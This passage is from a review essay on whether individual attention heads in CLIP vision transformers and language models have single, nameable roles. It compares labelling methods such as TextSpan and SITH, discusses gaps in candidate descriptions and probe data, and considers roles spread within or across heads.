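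The paper's examples fit this prediction. For one starting image, a colour head retrieved pictures of black-and-white objects, while the counting head retrieved pictures with two objects. The nearest neighbours differ between heads in a way that matches the heads' labels. This is better evidence that a head has its own role than another list of descriptions would be, because no set of candidate descriptions limits which images the head can retrieve.

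The test is informal, though, because the researchers chose the few examples and a person has to decide what the retrieved images have in common. Four pictures that each show two objects will have other things in common too. The dot product also tends to be larger for images that produce a large output from the head, so some images can rank high for many different starting images.

To check labels for heads that weren't hand-picked, Gandelsman and colleagues chose three of the 64 heads at random. For each of a head's top ten descriptions, they retrieved the three ImageNet images that matched best according to that head's output. The images fitted the description in most cases, which makes it less likely that the labels are accurate only for hand-picked heads. But this check doesn't test whether a head has only one role, because a head with ten unrelated descriptions could also pass it.

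### A second method on the same network

SITH, which derives its labels from a head's weights, gives a more independent check on the themes. Gentile and colleagues applied it to a ViT-L/14 model trained on the LAION-2B dataset with OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP. The 2023 study used the same architecture, implementation and training data. The heads also match by number, which would be very unlikely if the two networks had been trained separately, so the two methods almost certainly describe the same weights.

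The table below shows some of the overlap. The middle column gives shortened versions of TextSpan's five descriptions, and the last column gives examples from SITH's labels for some of the head's strongest directions.

| Head | TextSpan | SITH |
|---|---|---|
| L21.H11 | Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus, Seoul | ocean beach, surf culture, San Diego, southern California |
| L22.H2 | urban park, home interior, subway station, street scene, boating on a lake | outdoor stalls, conference center, store interior, metro stations |
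| L22.H3 | legs, jacket, helmet, scarf, table | classic pants, shirt arm, nest table, foot |
| L22.H7 | winter, spring, autumn, summer, posed shot | late December, winterwear, barren trees in winter |
| L23.H11 | letters N and J, serendipitous discovery, a fin, unusual angle | letters such as C, M and S |

Gentile and colleagues summarise L22.H2 as a head for locations and L22.H3 as a head for objects and body parts. Among the strongest pairs of directions in L22.H2, one reads house rooms and writes outdoor locations, another reads streets and writes event rooms, and a third reads backyards and writes shops. L23.H8 has a similar pattern for colours, with one pair that reads orange and writes purple and another that reads yellow and writes blue.

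SITH's scoring rule favours coherence within each label, but not a theme shared by several directions. The colour theme across the five strongest pairs of L23.H8 is therefore much better evidence for a colour head than any single list of reds.

L22.H3 is a less clear case. Both methods find clothing and body parts there, but also tables, and SITH gives one writing direction a label that combines shirts with tables. The table in TextSpan's list is therefore probably not an accident of the images or the candidate descriptions. The agreement supports both methods' labels as descriptions of what the head writes, but it is evidence against a single theme, since "objects" seems to be a broad name used to include the table.

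For L23.H11, however, the second method supports the view. TextSpan gives the head a mixed list, so it fails the rule above, but Gentile and colleagues describe it as a head for letters, with different directions for different characters. Evidently, a head with a mixed list from one method can still have a theme that another method finds.

It is unclear how often this happens. Gentile and colleagues report that the two methods agree on many heads, but they do not give the number of agreements and disagreements across all 64 heads. They show six of this model's heads in detail, but only the five strongest of each head's 64 pairs of directions. The weaker pairs might continue the theme or concern something else.

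### The same themes in other models

Finding the same role in more than one network suggests that it is not an accident of one training run. The universality hypothesis holds that different networks develop similar features and mechanisms when they learn from similar data. Gentile and colleagues offer their results as support for a version of this hypothesis that applies to whole heads.

They matched the colour head L23.H8 in ViT-L/14 with L11.H2 in the smaller ViT-B/32 and L31.H13 in the larger ViT-H/14. The letters B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number after the slash is the patch size in pixels. All three heads are in the last layer of their network. The location head L22.H2 has counterparts in ViT-H/14, at L31.H12, and in MobileCLIP ViT-L/14, at L22.H10. The MobileCLIP match is stronger evidence because that model has a different architecture and training procedure.

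These matches are between themes, and they do not show that the heads give similar outputs for the same images. ViT-L/14 also has at least five colour heads if we include L23.H8, so finding one somewhere in another CLIP model is an easy test to pass. The matches could have a shared cause, since captions on the internet often mention colours and places, and any network trained to match images with captions has to represent them. The matches do show that in several networks such properties are concentrated in individual heads, when they could have been spread evenly over a layer.

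Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, compared six CLIP models using two scores instead of examples. They ran TextSpan on the heads in the last four layers of each model, labelled five heads by hand, and gave these to ChatGPT as examples for labelling the rest. The entanglement score is the mean frequency with which heads share a label, so it is zero when no two heads do. The association score is the share of heads for which at least three descriptions fit the label, as judged by hand.

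| Model | Training data | Entanglement | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| B/32 | OpenCLIP, DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 |
| B/16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| B/16 | OpenCLIP, LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 |
| L/14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| L/14 | OpenCLIP, LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 |

The two large models have the lowest entanglement and the highest association, and Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are generally easier to interpret. (At one point their text describes OpenAI's large model as more entangled than its small ones, but their own figures show the opposite.)

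The entanglement score is a poor measure of whether heads have roles. Four heads that all deal only with colour would raise it, while four heads with no coherent property would lower it if ChatGPT gave each a different label. The comparison between model sizes is also unclear. Every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of heads out of the 64 in the last four layers of an L model or the 48 in those of a B model, so the entanglement score may be the share of these heads that have shared labels. If so, the large models have 22 and 23 such heads and the small ones have between 21 and 26, and the large models score lower mainly because they have more heads in total.

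The association score bears more directly on the view. For OpenCLIP L/14, the model in which Gandelsman and colleagues found their heads, a score of 0.562 means that 36 of 64 heads qualify. That is well above the 16 or more that pass the stricter rule, as expected when three fitting descriptions are enough. The small OpenCLIP models have only 7 and 8 such heads out of 48, while OpenAI's small models have 21 and 17, so size is not the only factor. The best-known examples of single-theme heads come from the model with the highest score of the six, and someone who started with OpenCLIP's B/32 might have thought such heads were much rarer.

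All of these models are versions of CLIP. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* gives a way to extend the comparison to other vision transformers. Its method linearly maps the contributions of their components into CLIP's space, where text can describe them.

### Specialised heads in language models

Work on language models supports a related claim, though the roles there are usually operations rather than topics. The well-known induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. The successor head moves from one item in an ordered sequence to the next, such as from Monday to Tuesday. Gentile and colleagues cite both as heads that researchers have found across many models.

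Recent evidence comes from an attempt to combine two kinds of attention. In standard attention, every token can draw on every earlier token, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces this with a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation but is worse at retrieving exact details. To combine the two, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, looked for the parts of a pretrained language model that need standard attention. They gave the model a task that requires finding information in a long text and measured how much each head contributed to the score of the correct next token.

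Heads in the same layer all receive the same input, but a few contributed a lot and many contributed almost nothing. The important heads were concentrated in the deeper layers. The outputs of whole layers changed gradually from one layer to the next, so there was no obvious cutoff for choosing between layers. Tan and colleagues therefore kept standard attention only for the heads that mattered for retrieval and converted the rest to linear attention. Their experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their version had seven linear heads for every standard one, and it matched the long-context performance of a model with three linear layers for every standard one.

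This is good evidence that heads are not interchangeable and that the head can be a more useful unit than the layer, but it is weaker evidence that each head has its own role. A head that contributes nothing to retrieval may do one or more other things, and a head that matters for retrieval may also matter for other tasks. Tan and colleagues also trained the model further after converting it, so the remaining heads may have adapted.

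The earlier work they review shows a similar pattern. Voita and colleagues identified heads specialised in position, syntax and rare words, and found that they could remove most of the others with negligible loss of quality. Wang and colleagues traced how the language model GPT-2 small predicts which of two people a sentence will name next, and sorted the 26 heads involved into seven classes by function. In both studies, only a minority of heads have clear roles. In the second, those roles are also parts of a joint computation, which is a more modest claim than saying that each head's role can be understood from that head alone.

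### Did the researchers read the themes into the lists?

A sceptic can object that people are good at finding a theme in any five phrases, especially if they may choose the theme after reading them. Gandelsman and colleagues assigned roles to attention heads this way, and "Objects" for L22.H3 is an example of the risk. Using ChatGPT to produce the labels, as Madasu and colleagues did, does not remove the problem, because a language model asked for a common property will usually supply one, and the five hand-labelled examples show what sort of answer the researchers expect.

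Chance does not plausibly explain the clearest heads, however. Suppose that TextSpan's candidate list contains one description for each of the 26 letters. Five descriptions drawn at random from the 3,498 would then all be about letters roughly once in 66 billion draws. Broad themes are more likely to arise by chance. If a quarter of the candidates mentioned a place, about one random list in a thousand would contain only descriptions that mention places. But even then we would expect less than one such list among 64 heads, and there are at least seven.

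TextSpan doesn't pick sentences at random, and the images or the candidate sentences could favour certain themes. But these alone cannot explain why the heads differ, because all 64 heads processed the same images and TextSpan chose from the same sentences for each. It still picked sentences about letters for one head, shapes for another and animals for a third, so some difference between the heads themselves must be responsible.

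The objection about selection is stronger. It doesn't undermine the showcased heads, but it limits how far one can generalise from them. In layers 20 to 22, 34 of the 48 heads fail the strict rule, and 28 of the 64 heads in the same model fail even the lenient standard of Madasu and colleagues. In a good control, people would name the themes of a mix of real and randomly assembled lists without knowing which were real. None of the evidence above includes such a control, so it remains uncertain how many heads fall in the middle of the range, where a theme is arguable. The location heads have at least been tested in another way, because Gandelsman and colleagues used the names to decide which heads to remove when they wanted CLIP to rely less on image backgrounds.

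## The view that unclear components lack the right candidate descriptions

A head's list of descriptions may be mixed because the right description is not among the candidates. Suppose that L21.H4, whose top descriptions are dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls, responds to one property that none of TextSpan's 3,498 sentences describes. TextSpan always fills its list, so it would return whichever sentences overlap with the missing one. The head would be as specialised as the letters head, and labelling it would only require adding the right sentence. Gandelsman and colleagues give this as one possible explanation.

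Stated this loosely, the view can't be refuted, because whenever a new description fails to help, one can reply that another is still missing. Some description also always fits, since even "dogs, bridges or the letter R" is a description. For the view to have content, the claim must be that the missing description is a short phrase people would recognise as naming one property, and that adding it would give the mixed list a dominant theme.

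### The worked example without "red"

The earlier example, a head with the two-dimensional outputs (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), shows the effect of such a gap. With "red", "dog" and "sunset" as candidates, TextSpan picked "red" and then "dog". Without "red", it picks "sunset" first, because "sunset" has a variance of 6.12 and "dog" has a variance of 1.

TextSpan then subtracts the sunset direction from everything. The four outputs become (0.6, −0.8), (1.56, −2.08), (−1.56, 2.08) and (−0.6, 0.8), and "dog" becomes (−0.48, 0.64). The remaining outputs all lie on one line, and the shortened "dog" lies on the same line, so dog accounts for everything that is left, a variance of 3.88. (Its score in this round is only 2.48, because TextSpan doesn't restore the vector to its original length.)

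| Candidates | First description | Second description | Total explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, dog, sunset | red, 9 | dog, 1 | 10 |
| dog, sunset | sunset, 6.12 | dog, 3.88 | 10 |

The total is 10 in both cases, so the variance explained by a full list cannot show that a description is missing. However, the variance divides differently between the two descriptions. Red accounted for 90% of it, whereas sunset accounts for 61% and dog for 39%. A head with one dominant theme now appears to have two unrelated ones, which is the pattern this view needs to explain.

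The first description gives some evidence of the gap. No single direction can explain more variance than the first principal component, the direction along which the outputs vary most, and computing it requires only the outputs, not any candidate descriptions. In the example, it is the red direction, with a variance of 9, while sunset explains only 6.12. A shortfall like this suggests that a better description might exist, although the better direction may have no name. If the first principal component explained only a fifth of a head's variance, no added description could account for most of the head's output by itself. The head could still have a coherent role, since a colour head has separate directions for red and grey, but the role would then need several descriptions with a common theme.

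### Comparing candidate sets for TextSpan

Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan with four candidate sets.

| Candidate set | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| General descriptions | 3,498 | ChatGPT, asked for characteristics of images in general |
| Common words | 3,498 | The most frequent English words |
| Class-specific descriptions | 28,767 | ChatGPT, asked for 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class |
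| Random vectors | 3,498 | Random numbers, with no text behind them |

For each set, they used TextSpan to select 10 to 60 descriptions per head. They then reduced each head's output to the part that its descriptions could represent and measured how much of CLIP's ImageNet accuracy remained.

Almost all of the accuracy remained with 60 general descriptions per head, but this proves little, because a head's outputs vary in only about 64 directions. Sixty random directions within that space would capture 60/64 of the variance on average, or 94%, regardless of their meaning. A candidate set could therefore keep almost all of the accuracy even if it contained the right description for none of the 64 heads.

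Shorter lists make a fairer test because ten random directions would capture only 16% of the variance on average. A list of ten can do much better only if the candidates point in directions that the head uses heavily. TextSpan would beat that average with random vectors because it picks the best ones, but it also picks the best sentences. The general descriptions gave higher accuracy than the common words and the random vectors at every list length that Gandelsman and colleagues tried, including ten. The three sets are the same size, so the advantage must come from what the sentences express. Single words may do worse partly because CLIP learned from captions, which are usually longer.

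The class-specific descriptions did even better when lists were short, and about as well as the general ones at 60 descriptions per head. This partly supports the view, because it shows that the general set lacked useful descriptions. But the class-specific set is also eight times as large and describes the same classes used in the accuracy test, and either difference could explain the improvement. If the view is right, heads with mixed lists should gain most from better candidates, but the test pools all 64 heads, so its overall accuracy can't show whether they did.

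In a later study of CLIP's neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues described each neuron's main effect as a weighted sum of text directions. They compared full descriptions with the 10,000 and 30,000 most common English words as candidates. Full descriptions did better when the sum had few terms, but the gap again closed with more terms.

The general set may lack detailed descriptions and ones that combine concepts, because Gandelsman and colleagues told ChatGPT to be as general as possible and never to join two concepts with "or" or "and". For a head that responded to wet streets at night, for example, the closest description would probably have covered only streets or only night. The class-specific prompt allowed more detail but forbade naming the class.

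After seeing their first results, the researchers added candidate sentences about colours and letters. These helped only the heads whose pattern was already visible. When a head's first list was puzzling, it gave no hint of which sentences to add, so the researchers added none for that head. Some heads therefore look clearer than others in the published lists partly because the candidates suited them better.

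### From 3,498 to 1.35 million concepts

Gentile and colleagues compared sets over a much wider range of sizes. They used four concept lists to label SITH's writing directions and compared the fidelity of the results.

| Concept list | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| TextSpan's general descriptions | 3,498 | Short descriptions of images |
| SpLiCE | 15,000 | Frequent words and two-word phrases from image captions |
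| WordNet | 153,000 | A lexical database of English |
| ConceptNet 5.5 | 1.35 million | A multilingual knowledge base |

ConceptNet gave the highest fidelity with all three selection procedures and at every list length from 5 to 50. This fits the view, but a longer list helps with any target, even a meaningless one, because it offers more vectors to choose from. Choosing several concepts per label increases this advantage, since there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose five concepts from the shortest list and about 4 × 10²⁸ from ConceptNet. Gentile and colleagues did not test a random list as long as ConceptNet, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better concepts.

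They also describe gaps in the shorter lists that are not due to size alone. TextSpan's sentences tend to summarise whole scenes, whereas a single direction in a head often represents a narrow attribute. The SpLiCE list, which comes from an earlier method for describing CLIP's representations, leaves out concepts whose similarity to another exceeds 0.9. This removes redundancy, but also distinctions such as the one between "cherry red" and "scarlet red", which matter for a head that deals with colours.

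Filtering produces a more serious gap. Both lists leave out unsafe content, but CLIP encodes nudity and violence in specific directions. Gentile and colleagues point out that one can identify these directions only if the list contains words for them. With a filtered list, such a direction would get the nearest harmless words as its label. Someone searching the labels for unsafe content would find nothing and might conclude that the network doesn't represent it. Here the view is clearly right, because filtering removed the description that was needed.

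A very large list of candidate descriptions introduces errors because it includes concepts that a curated list of image descriptions would leave out. One writing direction of L23.H0, the head for materials, concerns paper. Its label includes "putting images on paper" and "paper tickets", but the concept with the largest weight is "uncensorship". The label for a glass-related direction in the same head begins with "glass making", followed by "nanotherapeutics" and "vodka luges". In L22.H3, the concept with the largest weight for a direction about dresses is "iliotibial band", a strip of tissue in the thigh.

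Some of the odd matches contain a word related to the label's theme but use it in a different sense. "Outside budget" appears in a label about outdoor places, "street price" in one about streets and "credit plastic" in one about plastics. CLIP's text encoder apparently places these phrases close to the theme because of that word. Adding concepts can therefore bring a label closer to the direction while making it harder to read, even when the scoring rule rewards coherence.

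In the most direct test of a larger candidate set for whole heads, Gentile and colleagues reran TextSpan with the ConceptNet concepts, almost 400 times as many candidates as its original 3,498 sentences. A vision-language model then rated how well the labels matched images that they had retrieved for each component. With either set, they found that TextSpan gave coarser explanations than SITH and did not capture the full function of a head. The comparison somewhat favours SITH, because a label for one direction has less to describe than a label for a whole head. It also does not show what happened to individual mixed lists. But if the original sentences had been the main obstacle, the much larger set would probably have helped more.

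The head L23.H11, where only SITH found a letter theme, supports the same conclusion. TextSpan's candidate set contained many sentences about letters, and two of them, for N and J, were in the head's list. Since suitable descriptions were available, SITH probably succeeded with this head by labelling its directions separately.

### Gaps in the probe data

A suitable candidate can also score poorly because the probe images lack what it describes. If no probe image contained lettering, the output of a letters head would not vary with letters, and sentences about letters would explain little of its variance. Gentile and colleagues raise this objection to methods that rely on activations, which can mislabel a head because the dataset lacks a class of images.

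Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed how large the effect can be. They used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, once with images from ADE20K and once with images from Pascal. Both annotated collections are part of the Broden dataset. Sixty of the neurons got very different labels. The table shows a few examples, with the overlap score (IoU) of each label in brackets.

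| Neuron | ADE20K label | Pascal label |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 318 | computer (0.079) | TV (0.251) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

Neurons 9 and 318 got similar labels from both collections, but each of the other three got two largely unrelated labels. All of these scores exceed 0.04, the usual threshold for counting a neuron as a detector, so the threshold doesn't reveal the disagreement. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the concept from one collection usually scored below 0.04 on the other, which suggests that the labels don't differ simply because a neuron responds to both concepts, such as pool tables and horses.

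However, each collection has its own annotations as well as its own images, so changing the collection changed the candidate descriptions along with the probe data. The frequency of concepts also differed a good deal. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe data that resemble the network's training data.

More recent work shows the effect of ignoring this advice. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, examined 2,048 neurons of a network trained to classify bird species. When they used ADE20K as probe data, the labels included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are high for a network trained only on photographs of birds. They also labelled the network using bird images and a list of bird concepts, then asked 100 people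 to rate, from 1 to 5, how many of the concepts in the labels were relevant to the task. The average was 1.51 for the ADE20K labels and 4.30 for the bird labels.

The same problem arises in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer for text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from each dataset suggested a simple label, but the label differed between datasets. The top sentences asked about the meaning of songs in questions from Quora, described dated historical events in Wikipedia, and described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case in novels.

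Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 randomly chosen neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. They attribute this to the way BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

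These results partly support the view, because they show that missing data can distort a label just as a missing description can. They also count against it, because broader data made neuron 221 look less coherent, and it is hard to think of a short phrase that covers song meanings, historical dates and objects in pockets. A component may look clear only within one kind of data, and adding the missing data could then turn a good label into a mixed list.

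One safeguard against the illusion is to draw prompts from more than one source. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next word, using prompts from *The Pile*, a dataset that combines many smaller text collections. Its prompt sets came from at least two of these collections, which makes consistent behaviour more meaningful. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activation only in one kind of text.

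The other safeguard is to test a label on new images. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, labelled the 64 neurons in one layer of a scene classifier with concepts from a large hierarchy based on Wikipedia. They then searched Google Images for each label and accepted it if at least 80% of the images they tested activated the neuron. Thirty-two neurons passed, and for 29 of these a separate statistical test also showed stronger responses to images of the labelled concept than to other images.

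An earlier study that applied the same procedure to ADE20K confirmed labels for 19 neurons, but it used a different network, so the comparison doesn't show that the new data caused the increase. Half of the neurons in the newer study still have no confirmed label, despite the size of the concept hierarchy. The hierarchy may have supplied fewer candidate labels than its size suggests, because the procedure started from objects that annotators had marked in the images and kept only those whose names exactly matched an entry.

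### Letting a language model write the label

The obvious way to avoid an incomplete list of candidate descriptions is to have a language model write the descriptions instead. It can write any phrase, including specific or combined ones that nobody thought to list. How much this helps depends on what information the model is given.

When Madasu and colleagues had ChatGPT name CLIP's heads, they gave it only the descriptions TextSpan had already chosen. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) takes a similar approach and adds a Concept Consistency Score, which measures how well a head's descriptions agree with its assigned name. ChatGPT can use words that aren't in the descriptions, so it might well call a list of triangles and ovals "shapes", but it can't recover what TextSpan left out. In the worked example, it would receive only "sunset" and "dog", and might reasonably answer "outdoor scenes" for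 a head that mostly tracks red.

In the study by Madasu and colleagues, ChatGPT was free to use any words to label the heads, but many heads still got a label that fitted fewer than three of their descriptions. These heads may have no role, or their role may be missing from TextSpan's sentences. The result can't show which, because ChatGPT saw only those sentences.

One can instead show the language model the inputs that activate a component, as MILAN does when it captions a neuron's top images. This removes the candidate list, but the description still depends entirely on the probe data. Given the top Quora sentences for BERT's neuron 221, a language model would presumably write something like "questions about the meaning of songs", which would be accurate for Quora and wrong for Wikipedia. A description of the inputs would also miss what the component outputs, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues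 found can differ from what activates it.

Free text is more promising as a source of candidates for the labelling method to score. If a person or a language model looked at the images behind the largest outputs in the worked example and suggested "red", TextSpan would give it a variance of 9 and rank it first. A poor suggestion does little harm, because existing candidates score higher. This also tests the view, since a suggested description has to score higher than the existing ones on the same outputs.

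### What happens when someone adds the missing concept

La Rosa and Gilpin ran a test of this kind on a scene classifier. Their method replaces human annotation with a segmentation model that can mark any concept a user names, so the user can add a candidate by typing a few words instead of spending weeks drawing outlines. The method then builds logical formulas from the concepts, as Mu and Andreas did.

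The method labelled one range of neuron 1's activations "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", with an IoU of 0.093, using the concepts that ADE20K provides. The images seemed to show shops and shop windows, which ADE20K does not annotate. After La Rosa and Gilpin added these concepts, the method included them in the label and the score rose. The user changes only the list of concepts, so the method selected the new ones because they fit the activations better.

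In this confirmed case of a missing description, the original label was still coherent, since all of its terms concerned brand names, which are common on shopfronts. Mu and Andreas's "bullring" neuron was similar, because bullrings are close to the sports grounds that the neuron seemed to detect. If a reasonably varied list lacks the right concept, the best remaining candidate should be a near miss like these. In TextSpan's lists, later descriptions can look unrelated because they account for what the near miss left over, as "dog" did after "sunset", but the first description should still be close to the missing one. For L21.H4 the first description is "An image with dogs", and it is hard to think of a single property close to dogs that would also account for a bridge, the letter R and castle walls. This makes a missing description less likely for this head, though still possible.

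The larger vocabulary also left many labels unsettled. La Rosa and Gilpin compared labels based on human annotations with labels from their segmentation model, for the same neurons and images. The two approaches agreed on most concepts for weak activations but on only 56% of them for the strongest. Some disagreements were trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player". In other cases the images that activated a neuron clearly shared a visual pattern, but neither set of concepts included a name for it. La Rosa and Gilpin note that current segmentation models do not handle such patterns well, so naming a pattern and adding it to the list may not help.

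This suggests a weaker version of the view, in which a component has a single role but ordinary language has no short name for it. Earlier layers of CLIP, whose directions SITH reconstructed less well, may contain such components. An example image might convey the role better than any sentence. But this version, unlike the original, doesn't predict that a longer list of phrases will make unclear components clear, so it needs other evidence, such as people reliably picking out new images that activate the component.

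Giving each component more descriptions is a poor substitute for finding the right one, because people struggle with long lists. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 125 people, participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts and 56.8% when it used 32. Most preferred no more than 32. The lists that preserve CLIP's accuracy contain nearly twice as many, with 60 descriptions for each of 64 heads.

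Finally, if a component responds to several unrelated things, adding candidate phrases will not give it a single role. Gandelsman and colleagues report that the CLIP neurons in their later study are polysemantic, with large effects on images that show multiple concepts. Even a complete candidate set would produce a mixed but accurate list of descriptions for such a neuron.

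## The view that roles lie in parts of heads or in groups of heads

Explaining a mixed list by a missing description assumes that the attention head is the right thing to describe, which may be false. One head may do several jobs, or several heads may share one job, so that each head's output makes little sense without the others. Gandelsman and colleagues suggested the second possibility, that some heads have a coherent role only together.

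The architecture does not confine a role to one head, because later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. Each head's single set of attention weights somewhat favours specialisation, but it limits which positions the head attends to more than how many things the head can output.

One can cut any head into parts and call any set of heads a group. The view explains something only if the parts or groups are easier to describe than whole heads, and if changing one affects its own role and little else.

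### Several jobs inside one head

An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token it can attend to. The dot product of the query and a key is an attention score. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which determine how much the head attends to each token.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for separate jobs within this calculation in GPT-2 small. They multiplied each head's query and key weights into one matrix and applied singular value decomposition, the technique that SITH uses on CLIP's heads. This gives 64 pairs of directions per head, and each pair adds its own term to the score. Apart from a constant factor, the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

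$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two tokens' vectors, each with an extra 1 to account for constant terms.

Ahmad and colleagues gave every direction in the model a mask value between 0 and 1 to find out which directions a task needs. They trained these values to preserve the model's predictions while pushing as many as possible towards 0. On one task, predicting which of two people a sentence will name next, about 9% of the directions were enough for 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model.

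Earlier work described head 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9) as a "name mover", a head that attends to names earlier in the sentence and copies them. Ahmad and colleagues single out three directions in head 9.6.

| Direction | Tokens that get a high score | Mask value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first token of the text | 0.53 |
| 7 | Names and other entities, as opposed to actions | 0.64 |
| 28 | Names, especially when first mentioned | 0.97 |

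In the prompt "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", "Jerry" scores 2.87 on direction 7 and "went" scores −4.33. In another prompt, the first mention of "Kevin" scores 5.22 on direction 28 and the second scores 2.07. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head runs several independent computations at once.

These look more like parts of one job than three separate jobs. Directions 7 and 28 both favour names, which a head that copies names has to attend to. Attention to the first token is common across heads and probably absorbs attention that isn't useful elsewhere. The terms also don't have independent effects, because the head adds them before the softmax, and a token's weight depends on the total. Singular value decomposition produces orthogonal directions for any matrix, so their orthogonality isn't evidence that the network uses them separately.

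In another task, the same method seems to split one role too finely, across five directions. To complete the prompt "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", the model must give a number above 14. Head 9.1 helps by attending to the year that matters for the comparison. Direction 31 gave that year the highest score in every prompt, direction 3 did so in 99.8% of prompts, and three others with high mask values did so in 73% to 82%.

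What heads write provides better evidence for separate parts. The strongest output direction of head 9.7 promotes words such as "their" and "they", and the next strongest promotes "his" and "he". Ahmad and colleagues tested whether such directions control the choice of pronoun by setting each gendered direction in several heads to its average value for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". With the directions amplified fivefold, all of them changed. The directions therefore push the output in line with their top words, but the imbalance at normal strength suggests that other parts of the model also carry information about gender.

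The top words can also be misleading. The strongest output direction of head 11.7 promotes "herself" and "her", and its singular value is by far the largest among the pronoun directions Ahmad and colleagues list. But its average activation was almost the same in masculine prompts (0.755) as in feminine ones (0.774), and its mask value was close to zero. It promotes feminine pronouns about equally in both kinds of prompt, so it doesn't help the model choose between masculine and feminine pronouns.

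### Principal components of vision heads

CLIP's heads also differ in how much of their output one direction can describe. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) computed the principal components of head outputs in several large vision transformers, including CLIP models. On average, the first component explained about half of a head's variance in the early layers but only about 10% in the late ones. No single description can explain more than the first component does, so a longer list of candidate descriptions can't give an average late head one dominant label.

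Basile and colleagues then checked how far TextSpan's labels depend on the first component. Using the setup of the original TextSpan study, they chose five descriptions for the first component of each head in the last four layers and compared them with the five that TextSpan chose for the whole head. The two lists were extremely similar for the letters head, L22.H8, with a similarity almost five standard deviations above the average between TextSpan's choices and the full candidate list. For L20.H8, the lists differed substantially, though they shared some broad themes. They conclude that the first component captures nearly all of the role in some heads, while in others the role is spread over several components.

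A role that needs several components may still be a single role, as with the colour heads. Basile and colleagues also found that the outputs of late heads tend to lie on curved surfaces, so they can be described with fewer variables than the number of straight directions in which they vary. For example, if a head arranged the months of the year in a circle, the circle would take up two directions, but one number would be enough to give a month's position on it. Labelling the two directions separately would split one role in two.

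Still, the parts of a head seem to be useful separately. Basile and colleagues reweighted components within heads to amplify those relevant to a task and suppress the rest. They report that this brought classification performance close to that of full fine-tuning, with up to 10,000 times fewer trained parameters.

### Looking at every head in GPT-2 small

Most of the evidence so far comes from selected heads. In 2024, Krzyzanowski and colleagues inspected all the heads of GPT-2 small using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite this work in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of the heads.

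If that figure is right, heads with one clear role are the exception in GPT-2 small. But a failed interpretation could mean that a head does several jobs, that it does none, or that the method tested for the wrong thing. Successor heads are more specific evidence that one head can do several jobs. They are a standard example of specialisation because they continue ordered sequences, but He and colleagues note that they also complete acronyms, copy earlier tokens and help with greater-than comparisons.

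### One job across several heads

Two heads can have a clear role together even if each has a mixed role on its own. Suppose both heads write nothing for most images. For red images, head A writes (3, 2) and head B writes (3, −2), where the first number is the amount along the "red" direction and the second is the amount along "dog". Together they write (6, 0), which lies only along "red".

| | Red | Dog | Share of variance along red |
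|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 2 | 69% |
| Head B | 3 | −2 | 69% |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 100% |

With "red" and "dog" as candidates, TextSpan would give each head the list "red, dog", and a reader could reasonably be confused by "dog". The dog parts cancel when the heads' outputs are added together in the residual stream, so later layers receive only the red part. Labelling the sum of the heads' outputs would reveal this, but adding more candidate descriptions would not.

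He and colleagues discuss a more general version of this idea, called attention superposition. They use "attention unit" for an elementary operation in which certain tokens attend to certain others and move one specific piece of information. The hypothesis is that an attention layer contains more units than heads, so that one head holds parts of several units and one unit may be spread across several heads. The idea comes from work on neurons, where a layer can represent more properties than it has neurons if few of those properties are present at the same time. The drawback is interference, since a head's output for one unit can disturb the other units that share the head.

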